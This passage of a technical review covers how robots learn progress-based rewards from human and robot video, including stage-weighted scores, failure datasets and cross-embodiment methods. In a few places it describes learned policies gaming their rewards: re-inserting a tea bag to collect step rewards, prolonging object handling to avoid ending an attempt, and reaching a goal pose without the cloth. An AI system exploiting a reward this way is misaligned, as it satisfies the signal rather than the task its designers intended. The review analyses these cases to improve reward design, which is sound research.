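| Stages, but planning directly in pictures | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating remote-controlled robot demonstrations | 9 | 4 |

AVID needed about 20 minutes of human filming and about 130 key presses per task. In the coffee task, the robot only had to get within 5 centimetres above the button, because a programmed movement could then press it. Comparing the versions does not isolate the value of stages, because the version that used whole videos also learned in a different way, and the version that planned in pictures failed even though it had stages.

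The best stages for a robot sometimes differ from the ones a person would name. In the drawer task, Smith and colleagues added a stage for moving the arm up and out of the way, because the robot otherwise bumped into the drawer. They assumed that the human and robot pictures have a similar shape and viewpoint, and they trained a separate translation model for each task.

### SARM: progress within a stage

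A stage classifier does not specify how far along a stage is, which matters when the stage lasts a minute. SARM uses one network to predict the stage and a second to estimate the progress within it. People first mark the stages in the training recordings. The weight αₖ of stage k is its average share of the total time, and the score for a frame is

y = α₁ + … + αₖ₋₁ + αₖτ

where τ runs from 0 at the start of stage k to 1 at its end.

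Suppose the four steps of making tea take 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% of the time on average, so their weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2. Halfway through the third step, steeping, the score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. The table compares this score with elapsed time for two people at that point, one who has to search for the tea bags and one who answers the phone before adding the milk.

| Person | Bag | Pour | Steep | Finish | Elapsed time | SARM's formula |
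|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for tea bags | 120 s | 20 s | 40 s | 20 s | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Answers the phone | 10 s | 20 s | 60 s | 210 s | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Delays within a step still distort the labels, because SARM spreads progress evenly over the step's duration. But the error can't be larger than the step's weight, so two minutes of searching for tea bags can shift a label by at most 0.1. Another drawback is that the weights measure time rather than importance, so half of the reward for making tea goes to waiting. A designer can avoid this by setting the weights by hand.

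Chen and colleagues trained SARM on about 700 labeled recordings of remote-controlled robots folding T-shirts, with no human video. SARM then sorted 36 new robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures. It classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, a reward model without stages, and 24 for LIV, which was pretrained on human kitchen video and then trained on the same shirt data.

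The team also trained robots by imitation on 200 hours of folding, giving more weight to moments just before the score rose. The table shows the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Training | Shirt starts flat | Shirt starts crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all recordings | 1 | 0 |
| Plain imitation, recordings under two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

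With so few trials, SARM's lead over ReWiND could be partly due to chance, but its lead over plain imitation on all recordings is too large for that. Keeping only the fastest recordings helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones.

SARM needs new stage labels for every task. *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with 21 types of action that recur across tasks, such as pouring and pulling. One network recognises the current type and passes it to a second network that estimates progress. The second network is again trained to predict the share of the recording that remains, so its training target has the same weakness as elapsed time. Even so, the average squared error on ten tasks was 0.020 with the action types and 0.034 without them.

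Robots that practiced with SARM2's reward cleaned a whiteboard successfully in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 13 of 20 for a version of Robometer adapted to the same data. They folded crumpled shorts successfully in 8 of 12 attempts, compared with 5 of 12 for the adapted Robometer. All of SARM2's training data came from robots.

### ProcVLM: listing the steps that remain

ProcVLM outputs the current stage and the remaining actions before it estimates progress. For example, if the task is making tea and the tea is halfway through steeping, the remaining actions would be to wait, take out the bag and add milk.

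Its training labels are a compromise between counting steps and measuring time. If a recording of length T has K steps, a step of length L gets a budget of KL/T, limited to between 0.75 and 1.25. Within a step, the score rises in proportion to how much the picture changes, and dividing by the sum of the budgets puts the total between 0 and 1. If half of the visual change in the steeping step has occurred, the person who searched for tea bags gets a score of

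(1.25 + 0.75 + 0.8/2) / 3.55 = 0.68

and the person who answered the phone gets 0.54. These scores are much closer together than 0.80 and 0.20, though they still differ. Using visual change also means that a motionless pause adds very little progress. On video from a head-mounted camera, head turns would probably disrupt this.

Feng and colleagues gave the model one successful robot demonstration of each new task, then tested which parts of the method mattered. They measured how well the model detected success on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The full model scored 0.79. Without the written reasoning it scored 0.76, and without the earlier training on steps it scored 0.59. A version with neither scored 0.69, so the reasoning seems to help only a model that has already learned about steps.

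In a real-robot experiment, Feng and colleagues used ProcVLM's score to label parts of the demonstrations as good or bad, then trained a policy that takes this label as an input. Its success rate at stacking bowls, counting partial successes as fractions, was 83.3%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. ProcVLM was trained only on robot recordings, so AVID is the only one of these four systems that learned its rewards from videos of people, and it relied on a user to pick out the stages. The other three show that dividing tasks into steps makes rewards more accurate, but they do not show that steps found automatically in human video are accurate enough to do the same.

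### Steps that people skip or do in another order

Chen and colleagues discarded any recording that lacked part of the full sequence, which keeps the labels consistent but also removes valid ways of doing a task, such as making tea without milk. If the instruction asks for black tea, a designer can drop the weight for milk and divide the other weights by their sum. Suppose milk accounts for 0.1 of the last step's 0.2, so the other weights sum to 0.9. The score halfway through the steeping then rises from 0.55 to 0.55/0.9, or 0.61, and a finished cup of black tea scores 1.

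A step may also be unnecessary because it is already done. In the parcel task in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, the robot does not have to move a parcel that is already in the centre, so the progress labels include that step from the start. By the same rule, progress starts at 0.1 if the cup already holds a tea bag.

Changing the order of the steps causes a bigger error. If a person pours the water first, SARM's formula gives 0.3 after the pouring, although there is no tea in the cup. The score then falls to 0 when the person reaches for the bag, so a robot that worked in this order would lose reward for a useful action. A designer can avoid this by adding up the weights of only the completed steps, which gives 0.2 after the water and 0.3 after the bag. Some steps still depend on others. For example, steeping can't begin until the cup holds both the water and the bag.

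Automatic discovery has a related weakness. REMAP can match steps that occur in a different order, but it then orders them by average position. If half the people add the bag first and half pour the water first, the resulting order means very little.

### Boundaries that follow the speech

A presenter may start talking about steeping while still pouring. If the step boundary follows the speech, a robot can earn the full 0.2 for pouring when the cup is only half full. The designer should instead define boundaries by what happens to the objects. For example, pouring could start when water leaves the spout and end when the flow stops.

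Software can help find these moments. HiERO-StepG starts from the moment that best matches a step's description and extends the interval in both directions until the match weakens to a set fraction of its peak. Together with a filter for overlapping guesses, this raised the share of validation steps found from 41.0% to 48.5%. ProcVLM's use of visual change also limits the error if a boundary comes a few seconds early and nothing moves in that time, but it would not help with a presenter who gestures while talking.

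### Collecting the reward for a step twice

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.1 whenever a classifier detects that the tea bag has gone into the cup. By repeatedly taking the bag out and putting it back, the robot can collect 0.3 from three insertions without pouring any water. Rewarding the change in the total score removes this gain, as it did with the microwave door, but only if the model lowers its score when the bag comes out and the designer keeps the negative rewards. SARM gives no weight to moments when progress falls, which is reasonable for choosing what to imitate from fixed recordings. If the same rule were used to reward practice, the robot could collect more reward by repeating the step.

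A simpler safeguard is to reward each step only once per attempt. AVID has a similar effect, because the robot moves to the next stage only after a person confirms that the previous one is complete.

Some tasks do require repetition, though. One of SARM2's test tasks is to put plates into a dish rack, which usually takes five to ten rounds of picking up and inserting. If the robot is rewarded for inserting a plate only once, it gets no reward for inserting the rest. The designer can instead treat each plate as its own step, so each of eight plates is worth 1/8 of the total reward. The model then has to count the plates in the rack, not just recognise when one is being inserted.

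## Learning from accidents, mistakes and recoveries

A person loading a dish rack sometimes misses the slot, and the plate tips over. Footage of such mistakes is scarce but useful because it shows the movement without the intended result, while footage of successes always shows both. If the person then picks up the plate and tries again, that is good evidence that a tipped plate was not the goal.

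### Toddlers who finished a failed act

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested whether 18-month-olds can work out a goal from failed attempts alone. The study used five purpose-made toys, including a dumbbell that pulled apart, a loop that fitted over a prong and a string of beads that went into a cylinder. Forty children, in four groups of ten, had 20 seconds with each toy, so each group had 50 chances to perform the intended act.

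| What the adult did first | Intended acts performed, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Performed the act three times | 38 |
| Tried and failed three times | 40 |
| Handled the toy without trying the act | 10 |
| Did not touch the toy | 12 |

The adult missed in a different way each time and gave no sign of failure in words or facial expression. The children who saw only failures still did as well as those who saw the completed act, and were almost as quick. They could have copied the misses instead, since nine of the ten children in the group that saw the adult handle the toys without trying the act copied at least one of the adult's arbitrary movements.

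In a second experiment, 30 children watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell, and 30 others watched mechanical pincers make much the same movement. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the second. The path of the movement was therefore not enough to suggest the goal. Meltzoff cautions that the children may have seen that the act had a goal without thinking about the adult's state of mind.

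A reward model that needs a picture of the finished task could not learn from these failed attempts, because none of them shows the task finished. The attempts were still easier for the children to interpret than a stumble in a busy kitchen would be, because Meltzoff designed them to make the goal obvious to an adult, and each toy offered only a few things to do.

### Twenty thousand accidents

*Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019) introduces a dataset of 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, from compilations of "fail" videos on YouTube. Paid workers marked when things start to go wrong in all the test clips and some of the training clips. Three workers marked each of these clips, and their answers typically varied by about half a second.

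The dataset has three tasks. A model has to classify one-second windows as deliberate, accidental or the transition between them, find the moment of transition, and predict a failure 1.5 seconds before it starts.

Epstein and colleagues tested how much a network could learn before it was trained on any of these marks. In one exercise, the network was given 16 frames and had to predict which of four frame rates they came from. This requires some sense of how fast things normally happen, which helps in judging intent because a person who drops suddenly into a seat seems not to mean it, unlike one who sits down slowly. In two other exercises, the network had to identify a missing clip from the clips around it, or put three shuffled clips in order. The team then used the marked clips to train a simple classifier on the network's features.

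The table gives accuracy in percent. Kinetics is a collection of more than 600,000 videos with action labels. The team also fully retrained the network trained on Kinetics, using the marked clips. For the prediction task, they fully retrained every network.

| Method | Classify a window | Find the failure within 1 s | Within 0.25 s | Predict a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | Not reported | 88.0 | 62.1 | Not reported |
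| Kinetics action labels | 64.0 | 75.9 | 46.7 | 59.7 |
| Video speed | 53.4 | 65.3 | 36.6 | 56.7 |
| Missing clip | 50.0 | 52.0 | 25.3 | 51.2 |
| Order of clips | 49.8 | 43.3 | 18.3 | 51.0 |
| Amount of motion | 44.0 | 50.7 | 23.1 | Not tested |
| Always guess the middle | Not applicable | 53.1 | 21.0 | Not applicable |
| Chance | 33.3 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 50.0 |

Video speed worked best of the three exercises. With full retraining, it reached 61.6% on classification, close to the Kinetics result. On prediction, every method did barely better than chance.

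One objection to this footage is that people choose clips for compilations because they are spectacular, and the table partly supports it. Guessing the middle of the clip finds the failure within a second more often than two of the three exercises do, probably because editors keep a few seconds on either side of the accident. A robot's mistakes will not come at such predictable times. But the amount of motion alone is a poor guide to when the failure happens, so the better networks must use more than the violence of a fall. They had most trouble with accidents caused by the surroundings, such as slipping on ice, and with sudden interventions, such as a bird swooping in. They also did relatively badly when the person couldn't see something or didn't know it, for example that fire is hot.

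### Reading the goal from a failure

The labels in Oops! mark when a plan went wrong but not what the plan was. In *Learning Goals from Failure*, Epstein and Vondrick (2020) argue that a model trained on both deliberate and accidental action will still learn about goals. Their network, which never receives a description of a goal, encodes each second of video and then relates the seconds to one another. They train it to classify each second as before, during or after the start of the failure, and to detect when part of the sequence has been swapped or replaced.

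To find out what the network had learned, the researchers asked workers to describe the goal in each video and what went wrong, then reduced the answers to a subject, a verb and an object, as in "athlete wins game". They froze the network and trained a single linear layer to predict these words from its features. The layer got the verb right 29.7% of the time and all three words right 3.3% of the time. The figures were 27.3% and 2.1% with features from a network trained on Kinetics, which mostly shows successful actions, and 22.7% and 1.4% with random features.

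These gains are small and are weak evidence that training on failures caused them. The network trained on failures also had a component for relating moments to one another, which the Kinetics network lacked, and Epstein and Vondrick did not train the same design on successes alone. The scores also combine two questions, because for windows after the accident the correct answer was what went wrong rather than the goal.

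A second test is closer to what the children in Meltzoff's study did. Epstein and Vondrick changed the features of a failed action in small steps until the network classified every moment as deliberate, while keeping the sequence plausible. If the network had learned about goals, the changed features should represent the action the person intended. The true goal appeared among the top five guesses only 1.6 percentage points more often, and the description of the failure appeared 3.3 points less often. With Kinetics features, both shifts were 0.4 points or less. Researchers use the same procedure to find tiny changes that fool a classifier, so some of the "corrected" features may not correspond to any real action.

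*Tragedy Plus Time* (Chakravarthy, Fang and Yang, 2022) instead labels about 2,100 of the Oops! clips explicitly, each with one of 44 goals, such as jumping over an obstacle, and one of 30 accidents. For each training clip, the model gets only these two labels and has to work out which part of the clip each one describes. Training penalizes it for assigning the same seconds to both labels and for placing the accident before the goal.

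The model scored 35.0 out of 100 for locating the part of the clip that shows the goal and 26.0 for locating the accident. Without the two penalties, it scored 21.2 and 17.4. The model scored higher for naming goals (52.6) and accidents (41.1), where chance would give about 3.

However, an accident may not reveal what the person was trying to do. Someone who falls off a ladder may have been painting or changing a bulb. Chakravarthy and colleagues let their reviewer discard any clip in which the goal was ambiguous, and they dropped every label with fewer than 15 clips. Their scores therefore apply to common activities where an onlooker could name the goal, and nobody confirmed those goals with the people in the clips.

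### More recent models on the same clips

General video models have since replaced these specialised networks. *Black Swan* (2024) tests them with questions about 1,655 Oops! clips. When the accident was hidden, GPT-4o chose the right explanation of what had happened 65.1% of the time, compared with 90.0% for people. It scored 79.3% on a similar multiple-choice test that showed the whole clip, compared with 95.3% for people. But when it had to judge whether a single explanation was true of the whole clip, it was right only 60.1% of the time, compared with 92.0% for people.

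Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, look for the failure by measuring surprise. At each point in the video, a model writes several guesses about what will happen next and assigns each a probability. It then sees the next frame and revises the probabilities. The surprise is

S = Σ p_after log (p_after / p_before)

summed over the guesses. Suppose a person is pulling a microwave door, and the model gives "the door opens" a probability of 0.8 and "the hand slips" 0.2. If the next frame changes these to 0.1 and 0.9, the surprise is about 1.15. If it changes them only to 0.85 and 0.15, the surprise is less than 0.01.

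The moment the method scored as most surprising was within a quarter of a second of the marked failure in 62.9% of clips, about the same as for people. But it was within one second in only 69.1%, compared with 88.0% for people, so when the method missed the quarter-second window, it usually missed by more than a second. When Ravi and colleagues prompted the same underlying model to rate frames for surprise directly, it was right within a second in 9.6% of clips. Surprise also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A jar lid that comes off at the first try could score as highly as a dropped jar, so a robot would need another signal to know whether to expect a reward or a penalty.

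A model can also fail by assuming that an expected step took place. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 100 Ego4D videos, each with a segment missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right sequence of actions for 70% of the videos, but only 38% of its written summaries kept to what was visible. As a reward model, it might credit a robot for a step the robot skipped. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and today's leading models may do considerably better.

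### Quiet mistakes in kitchens and workshops

Some mistakes, such as forgetting the salt when cooking or fitting a wheel to a toy car the wrong way round, involve no sudden movement. They can't be detected from speed or violent motion, and they wouldn't appear in fail compilations. They are also closer to the mistakes a household robot is likely to make than the accidents in those compilations are.

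Two video datasets include people's mistakes. In Assembly101 (Sener and colleagues, 2022), people put together and take apart toy vehicles without fixed instructions, and the labels distinguish correct steps, mistakes and corrections. CaptainCook4D (Peddi and colleagues, 2023) has about 94 hours of people cooking from 24 recipes in real kitchens. They follow the recipe in some recordings and depart from it in others, for example by skipping a step or measuring an ingredient wrongly.

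Unlike most fail clips, these recordings can show an error within a longer procedure, sometimes followed by the repair. An observer can also judge each step by comparing it with the recipe. But following the recipe is not quite the same as achieving the person's own goal. Someone may leave out the salt on purpose, either because a researcher asked for an error or, at home, because they dislike salt.

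### Playing part of a success backwards

Training a progress score requires examples in which the score should fall. Robometer learns about failure partly from comparisons with failed robot attempts. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead creates artificial failures from successful robot recordings. It plays a recording forwards to a random frame i, then backwards for k frames. If the robot has just grasped a cup at frame i, the edited video looks like the robot picking up the cup and then losing its grip.

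The label follows the video up and down. In a recording of 100 frames that turns round at frame 60 and runs back 20 frames, progress rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40. With R for the model's estimate and T for the full length, the loss is

Σ (R(o₁ … oₜ) − t/T)² + Σ (R(o₁ … oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁ … oᵢ₋ₜ) − (i − t)/T)²

where the first sum covers the i forward frames and the second covers the k reversed ones. TimeRewarder also learns from reversal, but it compares two frames at a time, whereas this model sees the whole sequence, including the turn.

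Zhang and colleagues tested how well the model ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks it had not trained on. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with the reversed clips and 0.56 without them. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with the full reward raised the average success rate on five tasks from 12% to 68%, with a person confirming each success. The team did not repeat the robot practice without the reversed clips, so it isn't clear how much the clips contributed to this gain.

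Some reversed clips show physically impossible events, such as water flowing up into a jug or a cracked egg sealing itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that a robot will never produce such a sequence, so its scores shouldn't affect training. That is a fair answer for the impossible clips, but reversal still misses some real failures, as it does in TimeRewarder. A general model may also fail to detect that something is wrong. In an example from *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported anything unusual in a reversed clip of water being poured into a cup.

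### Lowering the score during a real error

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of real robot mistakes. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the exact frames of each error, such as closing the gripper on nothing or dropping an object. Every recording ends in success, so each error is followed by a recovery.

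Even here, only 263 recordings contain an error, and the marked frames add up to about 12 minutes. Most come from bottle recordings in which the robot acted by itself and a person stepped in when needed.

The marks determine the progress that the model should predict. Within a stage, progress normally rises at a steady rate α per frame. During an error of L frames that begins at progress v, it falls instead, by

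β = min(α, v/L)

per frame. The first limit means that progress never falls faster than it had been rising, and the second stops it from going below zero. After the error, progress rises in a straight line to the value set for the end of the stage.

Suppose progress has been rising by 0.01 per frame and stands at 0.40 when the robot drops a bottle. The error lasts ten frames, and the target falls by 0.01 per frame to 0.30. If 20 frames remain after the error and the stage should end at 0.50, the target then climbs by 0.20/20, or 0.01 per frame. A straight line from 0.40 to 0.50 over the same 30 frames would have reached about 0.43 by the end of the error. A robot rewarded for changes in that score would therefore have gained from dropping the bottle.

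The rule penalizes an error by how long it lasts, not by how much work it undoes. A robot that closes its gripper on nothing for ten frames loses 0.10, although the bottle has not moved. A robot that drops a bottle it was about to put in the basket also loses 0.10, although it may have to start again from the first stage. An engineer could lower the target to the value of the stage the robot has to repeat, but annotators would then have to judge how much work each error undid as well as its timing.

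REMORA, which was trained on these targets, uses a memory of earlier frames to tell similar scenes apart. On parcels, its average error was 0.011, compared with 0.018 for SARM, which was trained on the same targets, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake. On bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained a mistake, REMORA's error was 0.033 and SARM's was 0.035. SARM was better at putting the moments in the bottle recordings in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against REMORA's 0.959. REMORA's estimates were much smoother on both tasks.

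ReSTEP argues that reversed clips may not capture how real mistakes and recoveries unfold. This is plausible, but its experiments don't test it, because every version of the model was trained with the real error labels. A direct test would train one model on the labeled errors and another on reversed clips, then compare their scores during errors neither had seen. ReSTEP also does not train a robot with REMORA's estimates.

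In principle, the same rule could apply to video of people, since it needs only the boundaries of each stage and the start and end of each error. Cooking or assembly footage with labelled steps, mistakes and corrections nearly meets these requirements. The Oops! dataset falls short because it marks only where a failure begins, and many of its clips end with the person on the ground.

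## Carrying a score from human hands to a robot

A score that tracks progress correctly in videos of people can still fail on videos of a robot. The robot has a different body, and the camera angle and setting are usually different too. Researchers call these differences the embodiment gap.

A progress model trained only on successful microwave clips may track the hand, the door or an average of the two. If a robot misses the handle and pulls back anyway, the hand-based score is 1, the door-based score is 0 and the average is 0.5. The hand-based score can also be too low. A robot that opens the door by hooking a finger behind its edge may score only 0.2, because its gripper never made the usual movement.

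One remedy is to add robot recordings to the training data, as DVD does and V-PTR does in its second phase. Other methods try to use less robot data, or none.

### Matching moments across different bodies

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on videos of several different bodies doing the same task. It used a technique from *Temporal Cycle-Consistency Learning* (2019) that finds corresponding moments in two videos without labels.

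A network turns each frame into a list of numbers. Take frame t of one video, with features uₜ, and look for its match in a second video with features vₖ. The match is a weighted average of the second video's frames, with most weight on those closest to uₜ:

ṽ = Σ αₖ vₖ, where αₖ is proportional to exp(−‖uₜ − vₖ‖²)

Repeating the calculation from ṽ back to the first video gives each frame k of that video a weight βₖ. The weighted average position is μ = Σ βₖ k, and the loss is (μ − t)².

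Suppose we start at frame 6 of a microwave clip, with the door open. If the network barely distinguishes an open door from a closed one, half the returning weight may land on frame 6 and half on frame 1. Then μ is 3.5 and the loss is 6.25. If 90% lands on frame 6 and 10% on frame 5, μ is 5.9 and the loss is 0.01. Incidental details such as a passing shadow help the network less here than in time-contrastive learning, because the other video is unlikely to have the same shadow at the same stage.

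After training, the goal g is the average of the features of all the final frames. The reward for a scene s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where φ is the network and κ is a scaling constant, set to the average distance between the first frames and the goal.

The main test was a simple two-dimensional simulation in which four different agents swept three blocks into a zone. Three of the agents were sticks of different lengths, and one had a gripper. The long stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and needed 48 steps on average, while the gripper needed 111. Zakka and colleagues trained the reward on three of the agents and had the remaining one practise with it, leaving out each agent in turn. In every case, the agent left out learned at least as fast as it did with the true reward, which was the share of blocks in the zone at the end.

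A simulated robot arm also practised with a reward trained on real videos of people pushing a puck. It learned faster with this reward than with a success signal alone or with an earlier method that needs people to pair matching human and robot frames. However, the figures for the earlier method came from a different implementation of the learning algorithm.

For a harder visual test, the team filmed people moving five pens into one cup and then into another in nine ways, using their hands, tongs, tweezers and other tools. A bare hand took about 11 seconds and a pair of clamps about 38. When a hand left the pens in the first cup, the reward ended at about half the value it reached for a complete attempt. No robot practised this task, and the 2021 paper contains no training on a real robot.

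This method probably works better for moving pens than it would for opening a microwave. A hand can scoop up all the pens while tweezers carry them one by one, so the main thing the videos share is where the pens are. With a microwave, nearly everyone reaches for the handle and pulls, so the method could match up the videos by the position of the hand or tool as well as by the door. In one of the team's examples, an arm collided with a drawer without opening it and still earned some reward for moving towards it. The team considers this useful guidance, and it may be early in training, but it also rewards the arm's position. Clips of people opening the microwave door with an elbow or by its edge might help.

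The method also requires every video to show a success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies the case where some videos do not.

### Painting out the hand

Another way to stop a model relying on the hand is to remove the hand from the image. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, trained an image generator to fill in what the hand hides. The generator uses three earlier frames, where the hidden part of the scene may have been visible, and fills in the rest based on what similar scenes usually look like. Covering the hand with a black patch is not enough, because the patch still has the shape and movement of a hand.

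Erasing the hand also loses information, because its approach is the only sign of progress until it touches the handle. The team therefore put a green dot on the repaired picture where the highest point of the hand had been. For a robot, the dot goes at the highest point of the gripper, so the human and robot pictures look alike.

They trained progress models on about 1,000 EPIC-KITCHENS clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges, then tested them on 25 recordings of a hand-held grabbing tool doing the same tasks. The rank correlation between predicted progress and true frame order was 0.558 for the original frames, 0.605 with the hand erased and 0.614 with the dot added. Most of the gain came from erasing the hand, and the dot's contribution is too small to be sure of with 25 recordings.

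In a test on a real robot, the version with the dot gave higher success rates at opening a drawer than the other two. The robot had to learn only how far to extend its arm before closing the gripper and pulling back. The reward used just two pictures per attempt, which limited the processing time, since repairing one picture takes 13.6 seconds. The team acknowledges that this is too slow for real-time use.

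Two-arm tasks depend more on hand position. In *Ag2x2*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025) erased people from EPIC-KITCHENS frames and gave the network each hand's position as a pair of coordinates. They trained the network with time-contrastive learning, and the reward grows as the scene becomes more similar to a goal image. The table gives average success on 13 simulated tasks, with nine runs per task.

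| Source of the reward | Success |
|---|---|
| Ag2x2 | 73.5% |
| Hand-written reward based on object positions | 63.2% |
| Ag2x2 without hand positions | 57.3% |
| Ag2Manip, an earlier model that erases people completely | 56.4% |
| VIP | 26.5% |

Ag2x2 requires the user to specify the final gripper positions as well as a goal picture, which could explain some of its lead. To check this, the team also rewarded the two methods without hand positions for reaching the right gripper positions. Ag2x2 still led, with 69.2% against 57.3% for its own reduced version and 53.8% for Ag2Manip.

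Its worst task was putting a cube into a microwave, where it succeeded in two of nine runs, compared with four for VIP and six for the hand-written reward. Xiong and colleagues explain that the container's movement dominates the picture, so the reward hardly reflects the cube or the hands. Erasing a person stops the model from tracking human skin and fingers, but it doesn't identify which of the remaining changes matter.

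Another option is to translate the images. AVID turned images of people into images of a robot. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) instead translates the learner's images into the demonstrator's setting, where a model that predicts expert videos supplies the reward. Its real-robot test used a simulated robot as the demonstrator and only compared the rewards with the true ones on recorded episodes.

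### Rewarding the movement of the object

A designer can also base the reward on what happens to the object and leave out the hand. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Sim* by rebuilding the filmed scene in a simulator. They scanned each object and the room in three dimensions, filmed a person with a camera that also measures depth, and tracked each object's position and orientation (its pose) through the video. A simulated robot then practised moving the objects through the same series of poses. It received more reward the closer an object was, in position and angle, to its next pose. The team recorded the successful simulated attempts under varied lighting and camera angles and trained a policy for the real robot to imitate them from images.

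Over five tasks on a real arm, with ten trials each, the robot made about 30% more progress on average than with methods that copy the person's tracked hand movements. Following the hand's path relative to the object worked well in a kitchen scene, where the arm could move much as the person did, but failed on tabletop tasks, where it could not. When the team varied the starting position of a mustard bottle more widely, one minute of human video (not counting the time for the scans) led to 90% success at placing it, compared with 70% for ten minutes of remote-controlled robot demonstrations.

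Dan and colleagues restricted the method to rigid objects, which excludes a hinged microwave door. *GenFlowRL* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to describe an object's movement. A single position and orientation cannot represent a hinged door or a cloth. A few key points can represent the door but not the cloth, and a larger set of tracked points can represent both.

Any reward based only on the object gives the robot no guidance before contact, because the object doesn't move until then. X-Sim adds a reward for bringing the gripper near the object. GenFlowRL gives up to 0.25 for the approach, more for matching the expected motion, and 1 for completing the task.

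Such a reward also leaves the grip unspecified. In *HandMimicX*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that object-centred training often produces implausible contacts and finger positions. They take the hand's pose and points of contact from a single video and reward a robot hand for reproducing them as well as for moving the object. In simulation, an arm with this hand moved objects through five target poses in 85.4% of attempts, averaged over eight tasks. The added terms suit a robot hand with fingers like a person's but would be a poor fit for a two-fingered gripper.

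### Predicting how the object should move

Verghese and Atkeson's motion-based reward scores the movement of tracked points and needs no simulator or scans. It did better than VIP at opening a microwave. For each task, software finds the relevant object in the human clips and tracks a grid of points across the picture. It then subtracts the average movement of the background points, which removes most of the effect of head turns. A network learns to predict where the points will be in the next frame from the picture, the points' current positions and the fraction of the clip that has passed.

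When the robot makes an attempt, the same software tracks points on the object. If θ is the angle between a point's predicted movement and its actual movement, the point contributes

max(0, cos θ)

and the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A point on the door that moves exactly as predicted contributes 1, one that moves 60 degrees off course contributes 0.5, and one that moves backwards contributes nothing. A person's hesitation in a video distorts the reward only around that moment, whereas in a score based on time remaining it affects every earlier frame. Elapsed time still has some influence, though, because the network uses the fraction of the clip as an input.

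The cosine ignores speed, so a slow attempt can earn more than a fast one. With an average agreement of 0.8, an attempt of 20 steps earns 16 and one of 40 steps earns 32. In early tests, the robot learned to keep handling the object instead of finishing the task, because finishing ended the attempt. Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from the reward at every step, which changes the two totals to −4 and −8 and rewards finishing sooner.

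On the real robot, they first trained a policy on ten remote-controlled demonstrations per task. They then froze this policy and had a second network learn corrections to it during 100 practice attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They did this three times for each reward and task, and tested the final policy 20 times after each run. The table gives average success, with the results of individual runs in brackets. These individual results can be worked out from the averages and spreads in the paper.

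| Task | Before practice | Motion-based reward | VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 76.7% (60, 70, 100) | 23.3% (0, 10, 60) |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 73.3% (65, 75, 80) | 8.3% (0, 0, 25) |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 56.7% (45, 55, 70) | 21.7% (10, 25, 30) |

VIP wrongly gave credit for pulling back without the microwave handle, and the value function that the robot learned from VIP had the same error. In the microwave runs, success rose and then fell. In the cloth task, the goal picture showed the gripper above the two stacked corners, which is probably why the robot learned in one run to go straight there without picking up the cloth.

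The cloth results are the clearest, since the worst run with the motion-based reward was far ahead of VIP's best. For the microwave, VIP's best run equalled the motion-based reward's worst, and three runs are too few to say how large the true difference is. The gain on wiping the counter is also uncertain, because the 40% starting figure comes from only 20 attempts.

It is also unclear how much VIP contributed to the fall below the starting level. The corrections start out random and at first make the policy worse, and a reward with no useful information might have left it there. A run with a plain success signal would have helped settle this, but the team included one only in simulation. There, with eight runs per reward and about 20 times as much practice, the two rewards did equally well on opening a cabinet. On the microwave, the motion-based reward still did better and came close to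 a hand-written reward that used the door's true angle. VIP may therefore be usable with more practice, which is easy to provide in a simulator but hard to provide on a real arm.

The motion-based reward also had the advantage of a separate model for each task, which took 12 to 48 hours to train, while VIP is a general model. Verghese and Atkeson acknowledge this and hope to build a version that covers many tasks. A fairer test would give VIP further training on the same microwave clips. The results do support scoring the object separately from its surroundings. When the model predicted the movement of every point in the scene, the reward became noisier and a simulated robot learned more slowly.

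Some results involve too little movement for this approach. A microwave's start button moves a few millimetres, which may be less than the tracking error, and the soup inside heats up without moving. Wang and colleagues also warn that an object can move as predicted while the task fails. For example, a robot could carry a full bowl to the microwave along the right path but spill half the soup. If the tracked points are all on the bowl, the reward will be the same as if no soup had spilled.

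## Testing a learned reward and training a robot on it

Each of the usual tests of a learned reward checks only one property, so an engineer needs several. For example, a reward that doesn't penalise spilling soup will pass every test in which nobody spills any. The easiest tests use recorded video and should come before a robot practises.

### Rank correlation with time

The most common test takes clips of successes and checks whether the score rises as time passes. For a clip of n frames without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

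ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

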